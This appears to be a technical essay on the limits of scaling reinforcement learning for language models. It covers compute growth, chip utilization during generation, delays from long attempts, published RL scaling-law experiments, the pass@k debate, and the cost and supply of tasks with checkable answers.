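A single company's compute can grow faster than the industry's if the company takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how long chips take to go into service after they are sold. The world total would be about 16 million H100 equivalents if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. The AI labs inside Google and Meta may have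 used another 15%, though the two companies don't disclose how they divide their chips among these labs, cloud customers and systems such as ad recommendation.

So more than half of the world's AI compute was still in other hands, but exponential growth uses up such room quickly. If a group of companies multiplies its compute by a each year while the world multiplies its own by b, the group's share grows k-fold in

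$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln (a/b)}$$

years. Epoch AI works through a case in which the top two companies start at 20%, quadruple their compute every year and compete in a world that triples its own. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. With the more recent figure of 2.5-fold growth for the world, the share doubles in a year and a half and reaches 80% in three years.

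Reasoning training faces a second slowdown after the one Josh You described in 2025. While the leading companies still quadruple their compute each year, a tenfold rise in RL compute takes 20 months. Once their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's, at 2.5-fold a year, the same rise takes 30 months.

Faster growth in chip production would postpone this but would be very expensive. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's annual output. If the leading companies already used most of the world's compute, keeping up fourfold growth would mean more than doubling that spending every year, even though each dollar buys more computing power over time. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

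For now, the companies can afford a billion-dollar RL run. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. A billion-dollar run would be 2% of that. If OpenAI didn't do one, price alone probably wasn't the reason.

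### Experiments use more compute than final runs

Counts of training FLOP leave out much of the compute a developer uses. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

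By a rough calculation, a final run needs only a small share of the research budget. At 30% utilization, 10²⁶ FLOP takes 93 million H100 hours. At $3 an hour, more than the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips, that comes to about $280 million. Anthropic spent more than $4.4 billion on research compute in those six months, so one such run would have used at most about 6% of it. Four such runs would still have left three quarters for testing ideas, generating data, evaluating models, running internal agents and training models that the company never released. OpenAI split its compute in a similar way in 2024.

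A company could cut its experiments to enlarge a final RL run, but it would pay for this in slower improvement of its methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

$$(\text{research labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Under this formula, a company that halves its experimental compute keeps 73% of its rate of progress, and one that cuts it by a tenth keeps 95%. The exponents are assumptions, and the actual slowdown would depend on which experiments the company dropped. But the formula does reflect how labor and compute depend on each other, since researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work.

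This may explain why Anthropic kept its final runs small. If experiments find a better grader or set of tasks that makes each FLOP of RL twice as useful, that helps as much as doubling the size of the run, and the company can use the improvement again in the next model. Kaplan likewise credits better methods with most of the recent growth in capability, though he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

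### Why generating text leaves chips underused

FLOP counts understate how much hardware RL occupies, because generating text uses a chip's arithmetic units poorly. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second but can read only about 3.35×10¹² bytes a second from its memory. To generate a token, it has to read every active parameter, which takes 2 bytes each in the usual 16-bit format, and it performs two operations with each one. It therefore performs one operation per byte, though it could perform about 300 in the time it takes to read that byte. A chip that works on one attempt at a time spends almost all its time waiting for data from memory.

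Generating many attempts at once uses the chip more efficiently, because each parameter it reads serves all of them. With about 300 simultaneous attempts, reading the parameters takes as long as the arithmetic. Pretraining doesn't have this problem because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel. In generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip must produce each attempt's tokens one at a time.

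It is hard to keep enough attempts going, partly because models such as DeepSeek-V3 use different parameters for different tokens. V3 has 18 times as many parameters as it uses for any one token, so it needs roughly 18 times as many simultaneous attempts as a model that uses all its parameters for every token. That comes to over 5,000 attempts across the group of chips that holds the model.

The other obstacle is memory. For each attempt, the chips must store a record of all the tokens so far, called the key-value cache, and read it again for each new token. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, a conventional design, this record takes about 0.33 megabytes per token, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens needs 33 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V3's design compresses the record to about 0.07 megabytes per token, or 7 gigabytes for the same attempt. Even when compressed, the record grows with every token,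 and sharing the parameters among attempts does not reduce it.

Attempts also differ in length. If the average attempt in a group ends after 8,000 tokens, the longest runs to 64,000, and the training program waits for all of them before updating the model, the slots on the chips that generate the attempts are in use, on average, only an eighth of the time. Effects like these help explain how R1-Zero's training could use only a few percent of its chips' computing capacity.

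The spending implied by Kaplan's figure depends on utilization. If a model used 10²⁶ FLOP, half of it for RL, on H100s at $2 an hour, the RL would take 46 million chip hours and cost about $93 million at 30% utilization. At 5%, it would take 278 million chip hours and cost about $556 million. A company could have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a single RL run and still stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

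It also changes RL's share of compute. In the second case, if pretraining runs at 30% utilization, RL accounts for 50% of the FLOP but 86% of the chip hours. Measured in chip hours, the company has almost no room left to shift compute to RL, even though the FLOP count suggests that it could still double its RL. xAI said that Grok 4's RL matched its pretraining, but it is not clear whether it was counting FLOP or chip hours.

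Hardware is getting better at generating long texts, which both running AI agents and RL depend on. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same chips should therefore allow RL to grow somewhat faster than the FLOP totals. This gain is also one-time, since utilization can't rise above 100%, but a developer that starts at 5% has much room to improve.

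### Long attempts take time

More chips let a model make more attempts at once, but they do little to make one attempt finish sooner. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of a million tokens lasts 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours. If the training program waits for each group of attempts to finish before it updates the model, 1,000 updates take about 116 days. Any time an agent spends waiting for software to compile or a web page to load adds to that total.

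This problem was hard to see in the early reasoning models because their attempts were short. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps in about 198 hours on 512 chips, or 69 seconds per step. To save time, it generated 8,192 attempts per round and divided them among 16 steps, so the run needed only 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each. With million-token attempts, the same run would take 75 days, or more than three years if each step needed a new round.

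The delay limits how much compute a run can put to good use. Say a developer wants to spend 5×10²⁵ FLOP on RL for a model of V3's size, with million-token attempts. By the 8N rule, each attempt takes about 3×10¹⁷ FLOP (in practice more, because long texts need extra arithmetic), so the budget is enough for about 170 million attempts. If the schedule allows only 1,000 steps, each step has to include 170,000 attempts, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. More attempts per step make each update more accurate, but random error falls only with the square root of the number of attempts. Using 330 times as many therefore reduces the error in each update by a factor of about 18, without increasing the number of updates.

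Developers can also make each attempt faster by giving each chip fewer attempts to work on at once. Each parameter the chip reads is then used for fewer tokens, so utilization falls and the same number of attempts takes more chip hours.

Asynchronous training avoids much of the waiting. The developer divides the chips into two groups, one that generates attempts continuously and one that trains on whichever attempts have finished, then sends the new parameters back to the generators. This way, no chip has to wait for the longest attempt. AReaL, an open training system that researchers at Tsinghua University and Ant Group presented in 2025, used this method to more than double training speed on the same number of chips. The two groups can be in different buildings, because only finished attempts and updated parameters travel between them. V3's 671 billion parameters, at one byte each, take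 about a minute to send over a connection of 100 gigabits a second.

The cost is that the model learns from out-of-date attempts. If the trainers update the model every ten minutes, an attempt that began 2.8 hours ago comes from a version that is about 17 updates old. The current model might no longer write such a solution, so making it more or less likely is not quite the right correction. The usual remedy is to weight each token by the ratio

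$$\rho = \frac{\text{probability under the current model}}{\text{probability under the model that wrote it}}$$

so that text the current model would rarely write counts for less. Over a whole attempt, the exact weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, and this product is very unstable. If every ratio is 1.001, the product over 10,000 tokens is about 22,000. Developers therefore usually apply the ratio to each token separately and cap it, which keeps training stable but makes the correction only approximate. They can also discard attempts that are too old, and then the compute that went into them is lost.

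Asynchrony also doesn't shorten the wait to see how an update affects the outcome of a full attempt. With an update every ten minutes, 1,000 updates take a week instead of 116 days, but that wait is still 2.8 hours. A week therefore has room for only about 60 successive rounds of attempts in which each round can build on the results of the one before.

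## What more reinforcement learning buys

A developer with more compute for RL still has to ask how much it will improve the model. In May 2025, Josh You had little evidence on this beyond OpenAI's charts and DeepSeek's plot for R1-Zero. Researchers have since run controlled experiments that keep the model and problems the same and vary only the amount of RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large one in October 2025, which used more than 400,000 hours of chip time.

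### An S-shaped curve

Most of these experiments used a model of 8 billion parameters and a collection of 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which the researchers kept out of training. Every 100 steps the model made 16 attempts at each of those 1,000 problems. The share of correct attempts, or pass rate, was the measure of progress. Plotted against compute on a logarithmic axis, it followed an S-shaped curve, which climbs slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears a limit:

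$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute spent on RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling the pass rate would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B is how steeply the pass rate rises around that point.

The longest run took 100,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips. Its fitted ceiling was 0.645, its midpoint about 10,900 hours and its steepness 1.70. With those values, the formula gives the worth of the next tenfold rise at any point:

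| Compute so far | Chip hours | Share of possible gain already made | Added by the next tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of midpoint | 109 | 0.04% | 2 points |
| 10% of midpoint | 1,090 | 2% | 48 points |
| midpoint | 10,900 | 50% | 48 points |
| 10 times midpoint | 109,000 | 98% | 2 points |

The top two rows reflect the formula more than the actual run, because Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve only to results after the first 1,500 hours. Before then, the pass rate climbed faster than an S-curve. The bottom row is more informative because the run stopped near that point, so another 900,000 hours on the same model and problems would have barely raised the pass rate.

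This complicates the estimate that progress from RL compute would fall to a fifth of its earlier speed once growth in compute slowed. That estimate assumed every tenfold rise in compute brings the same gain. This is roughly true around the midpoint, where slower growth in compute would slow progress. Near the ceiling, slower growth would make very little difference, because the gains from training that model on those problems would be ending anyway.

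The curve is less steep for code, with a steepness of only 1.09 when the model trained on mathematics and code together. At that steepness, ten times the midpoint compute takes the model to 92% of its possible gain, and another tenfold increase adds 7 points.

### What moves the ceiling

The formula holds for one model, one set of problems and one way of training. If a developer changes any of these, the ceiling can move:

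| Run | Ceiling | Midpoint (chip hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same model, attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Same model, 2,048 attempts per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer attempts and larger batches both raised the ceiling on performance, but the model needed about four times as much compute to get halfway to it. A developer that judged these settings by a short run would have rejected them. The larger model had a higher ceiling and needed less compute to get halfway to it. It passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

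Some changes to the training program also mattered a lot. The program that generates attempts and the program that learns from them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these differences distort the ratio that corrects for out-of-date attempts. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Capping the ratio differently also raised the ceiling, as did dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how the program averages over tokens, how it normalizes scores, and whether the chips generate new attempts continuously instead of waiting for each update.

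Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then undid them one at a time. This made the distinction between choices that affect the ceiling and choices that affect speed less clear, because the ceilings differed by no more than about 0.02, which is also how much identical runs differed. For example, going back to the older loss function lowered the steepness from 2.01 to 1.77 but didn't change the ceiling. Apparently several of the fixes prevent the same instabilities, so a recipe can do without any one of them. They aren't always interchangeable, though, since the more precise arithmetic helped again on the larger model.

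A plateau in RL may come from a flaw in the training recipe, and buying more chips would then waste money. A published ceiling therefore applies to the setup that was tested, with the methods available at the time.

### How far researchers have checked the curve

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. For Llama 4 Scout, they extrapolated from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These are good results, but they extend the curve by a factor of two or three, and Josh You's question concerns factors of ten to a thousand. The prediction also depends on the formula, since a power law, which is the usual choice for pretraining, predicted from the same 50,000 hours that the model would eventually solve every problem.

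A partial run may not reveal a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps and fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Both matched the data almost perfectly. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code bent toward a ceiling. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

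The same paper mentions that Meta reported straight-line gains for its model Muse Spark in April 2026. These gains show that Meta had not yet reached a plateau, but not how far away one was.

The longest extrapolations come from games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They tested their predictions at ten times the compute used for fitting, then relied on them for a run a hundred times larger. Raw game scores were too irregular to extrapolate, so they used the Elo system from chess to rate each agent by how often it outscored the others. Each tenfold increase in compute added 220 to 240 points, which on the usual Elo scale means outscoring an agent trained with a tenth of the compute about four times in five.

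An Elo rating has no maximum, so it can keep rising in a straight line, whereas a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The pattern still had exceptions, such as Craftax, where the best network size did not grow steadily with compute. The researchers doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

### Problems, attempts and steps

A total amount of compute leaves open how to spend it. A developer can include more problems in each update, make more attempts at each problem, or run more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, write the budget as a product:

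$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

Here $B_p$ is the number of problems per update, $n$ the number of attempts at each problem, $M$ the number of updates, and $C$ the total number of attempts. The researchers varied these quantities in experiments that took about 120,000 H200 GPU-hours. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on two sets of mathematics problems. The main model initially solved the easy problems in 30% to 60% of attempts and the hard problems in at most about 6%.

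The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then leveled off. With 32 problems per update, small groups of attempts gave faster early progress, but on the easy set groups of 512 gave better final results. Larger groups, up to 2,048, brought no further benefit. On the hard set the best number was lower, and groups of 512 gave worse final results than smaller ones.

Larger groups of attempts helped the model solve more of the hard problems at least once in four tries, but an intermediate group size gave the best average score. Larger groups are more likely to include a rare success. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts have an 8% chance of including a success, while 128 attempts have a 72% chance. But larger groups also used a lot of compute on problems that never yielded a success, which left less for updates that would have improved the model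 on problems within its reach.

On easy problems, large groups mostly made the model more consistent, so that it succeeded in four out of four attempts. They also reduced interference, in which learning one problem undoes progress on another. With groups of eight, the model's success rate on some problems fell from at least 30% to nearly zero.

The number of problems per update mattered less than the number of attempts per problem. On the easy set, varying the number of problems changed the score by 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for the number of attempts. On the hard set the effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%. Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total batch size fixed.

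Making more attempts at each problem is a good use of extra compute, up to a point that depends on the problems. With only 500 training problems instead of 6,000, making 512 attempts at each led to overfitting, meaning that the model kept improving on the training problems while its score on new ones fell.

### How pretraining changes the returns

The experiments so far start from a finished base model. To find out how pretraining affects the results of RL, researchers would have to pretrain many models and run RL on each, which takes far too much compute with full-size language models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* instead uses small language models that play chess.

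The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on move sequences from human chess games. They then showed the models examples of reasoning about possible continuations of a game, and used RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if it found every correct move and 0 if it missed any. The scaling law is based on 36 runs with four sizes of model, from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

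The resulting law combines both stages of training:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - 20)$$

R is the pass rate on puzzles of medium difficulty, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the RL compute in FLOP. The term f(L) is the pass rate after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and g(N,T) is the amount each further tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the pass rate.

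A model with a lower pretraining loss reaches a higher pass rate for the same RL compute. By the fitted curve, cutting the loss from 0.46 to 0.45 raises the pass rate at 10²⁰ FLOP from about 38% to 43%. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens also adds a little under two percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Better pretraining raised the estimated ceiling as well for the 20-million-parameter models, the only ones trained long enough to approach a plateau.

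At small budgets, nearly all the compute was best spent on pretraining, because a weak model rarely solves a puzzle and RL has little to reinforce. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. When the researchers also used the law to choose the model's size, the best share was about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model first became the best choice, and 28% where a 680-million-parameter model did.

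It would be tempting to extend this trend to frontier models and conclude that RL should eventually take most of the compute. There are several reasons not to:

- The analysis stops at 10²¹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.
- The law is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which approximates the middle of an S-curve. It has no ceiling, although a pass rate cannot exceed 100%.
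- When the researchers left out the 680-million-parameter models and predicted their results from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, about three times as large as for any other size. That was a step up in size of only 3.4 times.
- The chess models use a vocabulary of 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world, and a program can grade every puzzle exactly.
- The optimum is broad, so quite different divisions give nearly the same pass rate.

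The researchers repeated part of the experiment with language. They took 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, and trained each on mathematics problems with RL. Again, longer pretraining led to higher scores and faster gains. This supports the link between pretraining and RL, but it doesn't test how best to divide compute between them, so there is still no good evidence on whether xAI used too much or too little by giving RL half of Grok 4's training compute.

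### One bit per attempt

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, makes a more general argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He argues that RL must be inefficient because the model gets only one score for a whole attempt, while pretraining corrects it at every token.

Information theory puts a number on this. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information, so unlikely events carry more. If the model succeeds with probability p, a success carries −log₂ p bits and a failure −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average information in one grade:

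$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail grade carries at most one bit of information, when the success rate is 50%. It carries 0.47 bits at 10% or 90%, 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%, and none at 0% or 100%, which is consistent with GRPO getting no learning signal when all the grades in a group are identical. At a 1% success rate, a success carries 6.6 bits, but the model needs about a hundred attempts to get one.

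Ord estimates that a token of text carries about 3 bits for most of pretraining. At 6N FLOP per token for pretraining and 8N for RL, a 10,000-token RL attempt at the ideal success rate yields about 40,000 times less information per FLOP than pretraining. With million-token attempts, which Ord thinks likely for agents working on long tasks, it yields about 4 million times less.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. For example, R1-Zero's AIME accuracy rose fivefold over training that used 5.3 million right-or-wrong grades, which carried at most one bit each, or roughly 660 kilobytes in all. The pretraining text of its base model carried about 5.5 terabytes, at 3 bits per token. But much of what a model absorbs in pretraining, such as the exact wording of a comment on a discussion board, has no bearing on mathematics,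 while a grade always concerns the task being trained.

Developers can also get more than one bit of information from an attempt by giving credit for partial success, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits this way. They can also choose problems the model solves about half the time. Better pretraining helps as well. If it raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 10%, each grade carries about 40 times as much information. This may partly explain why the chess models with more pretraining learned faster from RL.

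The argument is also weaker evidence about scaling than it seems. If RL always yielded 40,000 times less information per FLOP, its curve would sit further to the right on a logarithmic axis, but each tenfold increase in compute would bring the same gain as before. The returns get worse only if the handicap grows during training, as it does when attempts get longer. Going from 10,000 tokens to a million cuts the information per FLOP a hundredfold. Ord argues separately, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that RL scales poorly compared with longer thinking, because it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies that the data on RL are thin.

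Ord thinks RL succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. He expects models to improve on the subjects their developers train them on, but to gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with pretraining. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found partial support for this when they trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one improved and the other got worse.

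But scarce information can't be the whole explanation. In the same study, training both models to imitate worked solutions, which gives a signal at every token, damaged their other abilities more than RL did. The Gemma model got worse on every test outside mathematics. The breadth of pretraining probably comes more from the variety of its text than from the number of bits.

### New abilities or better reliability

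Researchers also disagree about whether RL enables a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. If RL only improves reliability, pretraining sets the limit on how far it can go.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

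$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 measures reliability, and pass@k for large k measures coverage, the range of problems that the model can solve at all.

Reinforcement learning (RL) can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) while lowering the share of problems it solves at least once in many attempts (pass@k). Suppose a base model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%. But pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the base model almost always solves both problems at least once in 256 attempts, while the trained model never solves the second.

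*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found that models trained with RL did better than their base models when given few attempts at a problem, but the base models caught up or overtook them when given many. The paper concluded that RL mainly raises the probability of reasoning that the base model was already likely to produce.

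One weakness of the test is that lucky guesses count. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite later work showing that the comparison can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the answer.

In *ProRL*, published the same year, Liu and colleagues argued instead that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 chip hours, with measures to keep its attempts varied, and reported solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

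In 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both effects. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before RL, both rose, pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The effect also depended on the training problems. RL on mathematics alone and RL on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems moved the model's coverage on a programming test in opposite directions.

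The chess experiments show both effects within a single model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This explains why pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models while pass@1 rose.

A rise in pass@k doesn't prove that the model has learned a new method, because RL can widen coverage just by making rare but valid strategies more common, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues show mathematically. They also compared the strategies that the Qwen model used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the later attempts used a strategy that didn't appear in the earlier 16. Those strategies may not be new to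 the model, since one that the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 72% of cases.

The same issue affects tests on very hard problems. The *IsoCompute Playbook* includes experiments on problems that the base model failed 128 times in a row, and larger groups of attempts still increased the number that the model later solved. But a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 128 attempts more than a quarter of the time. To show that an ability is new, researchers would need far more attempts, or problems that the base model could not plausibly solve by chance.

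Whether RL adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable often matters less to users. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is useful only if the user can run a thousand attempts and recognize the right answer. If RL raises the rate to one in two, the user gains an ability that was impractical to use before, even if the base model already had it. For a problem that the model never solves, the developer needs a better base model, easier problems that lead up to the hard one, or a grader that gives partial credit.

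## The supply of tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning uses up its tasks, because a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail teaches the model nothing. If the model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of n attempts includes both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

In a group of 16 attempts at a task, the chance of getting both successes and failures is almost 100% when the model succeeds half the time. It falls to 81% at a success rate of 90% and to 15% at 99%. Tasks that are too hard are just as wasteful. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it learns from only 1.6% of the groups. To keep training, a developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks that the model can still sometimes solve.

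For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers what they look for in a task. Several wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If the model never succeeds, the task may be impossible, and the buyer can't rule that out unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Another wanted a smooth range of difficulty, so that the model can start solving harder tasks as it improves.

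### How many tasks a large run needs

The number of tasks a run can use follows from its compute:

$$\text{tasks} = \frac{C}{8N \cdot L \cdot k}$$

C is the RL compute, N the number of active parameters, L the average number of tokens per attempt, and k the number of attempts at each task over the whole run. 8N is the usual count of FLOP per token.

Suppose a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP on RL for a model with 100 billion active parameters, and the model makes 160 attempts at each task, for example 16 in each of ten passes through the collection. Each token takes 8×10¹¹ FLOP, so the budget covers about 1.25×10¹⁴ tokens. The number of tasks needed to use up that budget then depends on the length of an attempt. The last two columns are based on the usual price range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave, $200 to $2,000 per task.

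| Tokens per attempt | Tasks needed | Cost at $200 each | Cost at $2,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 39 million | $7.8 billion | $78 billion |
| 100,000 | 7.8 million | $1.6 billion | $16 billion |
| 500,000 | 1.6 million | $310 million | $3.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 780,000 | $160 million | $1.6 billion |

Doubling N, L or k halves the number of tasks, so the most important assumption is the one with the widest range of plausible values, which is L, the length of an attempt. R1-Zero's attempts were several thousand tokens long, while an agent's can take a million. The other two vary much less. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters (N), and a larger model might have ten times as many. R1-Zero made about 26 attempts per problem (k), and a developer that reuses its tasks in several runs might make 300.

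The number of tokens a model uses to attempt an RL task has been growing quickly. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) put the average attempt at SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs, at about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, the tasks that leading developers used for RL in August 2025 took about 100,000, and they cited an Epoch AI estimate that lengths were growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the average would reach a million tokens around the start of 2027.

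Longer attempts make the shortage of tasks much less severe. With attempts as short as R1-Zero's, a thousandfold rise in its compute would have required about 200 million problems. With million-token attempts, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than most Claude models released in 2026 used for all their training, needs fewer than a million. But a task that takes a model a million tokens is harder to write than a competition problem, so its price will tend toward the upper end of the range or above it.

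### Reusing scarce tasks

Zelin Tan and colleagues tested how far a small collection can stretch. For *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, they ran RL on 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and share one architecture. The models trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems, arranged from easy to hard. The researchers then measured the error rate, L, on 500 problems they had kept out of training, and fitted a power law:

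$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log X + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

X is either the compute or the number of problems. E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters. The slope k(N), which is different from the k in the task count above, determines how fast errors fall as X grows. It rises with model size but levels off toward K_max, and N₀ is the model size at which it reaches half of K_max.

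The slopes for the number of problems are small. An earlier version of the paper, which covers models of up to 14 billion parameters, puts them at 0.007 for the smallest base model and 0.074 for the largest. Ten times as many problems would therefore cut the smallest model's errors by less than 2% and the largest model's by about 16%. To halve its errors, the largest model would need about 12,000 times as many problems. The formula may be too optimistic for long runs, since it lets errors fall toward zero without a ceiling like the one Khatri and colleagues found.

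Larger models learned more from each problem, but the advantage grew more slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion one because each training step used less compute, so it could train for more steps. The same formula fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, so the pattern isn't unique to Qwen.

For a developer short of tasks, the most useful result is that a model can keep learning from the same tasks over many passes. Tan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on smaller and smaller collections of tasks, keeping the total amount of training and the mix of difficulty fixed. The model did about as well with 25 passes through a small collection as with one pass through a large one, but at 100 passes it overfitted and did worse on new problems. The earlier version of the paper also compared groups of 4 to 32 attempts and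 found that the model learned the most from each problem with the largest groups.

If 25 passes were safe in a large run, with 16 attempts per pass, the model could make 400 attempts at each task instead of 160. That would reduce the number of tasks needed from 39 million to 16 million, or from 780,000 to about 310,000. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, because its 25-pass run was short and used no more than about 2,000 problems. A frontier model in a much longer run would master many of its tasks well before the twenty-fifth pass.

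### Problems and code that already exist

Exam and competition problems were the first source of tasks with checkable answers. They took almost no work to obtain because teachers and contest organizers had already written them. Research collections contain about 50,000 problems, and R1-Zero's collection had about 208,000. Grading also takes little work because a program can compare the final number with the answer key.

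Hard problems are scarce, though. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 problems for one stage of RL, according to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025). Each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still solvable, and together they had to cover many subfields. Finding such problems takes a lot of compute because the model has to try each candidate repeatedly to reveal its difficulty. Developers also hired people with science doctorates to write new ones. By the time of Barber and Denain's interviews, one source thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said that they were easy to make but did less to improve other abilities.

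Software offers harder tasks and often comes with its own grader. Programmers write automatic tests for their code, and a public repository keeps every past change. A developer can restore a project to the moment before a bug was fixed, ask the model to fix it, and run the tests. SemiAnalysis describes how SWE-rebench, a public collection, automates the work:

1. The pipeline starts from 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 30,000 repositories.
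2. It keeps those that the project accepted, that describe the problem well enough, and that add or change tests.
3. A language model reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it.
4. The pipeline runs the tests before and after the original fix. At least one must fail before and pass after, and no other test may break.

Only 21,336 tasks survived, fewer than 5% of the candidates. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub for V3.2. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run would need about 30 times as many, even if each attempt used a million tokens.

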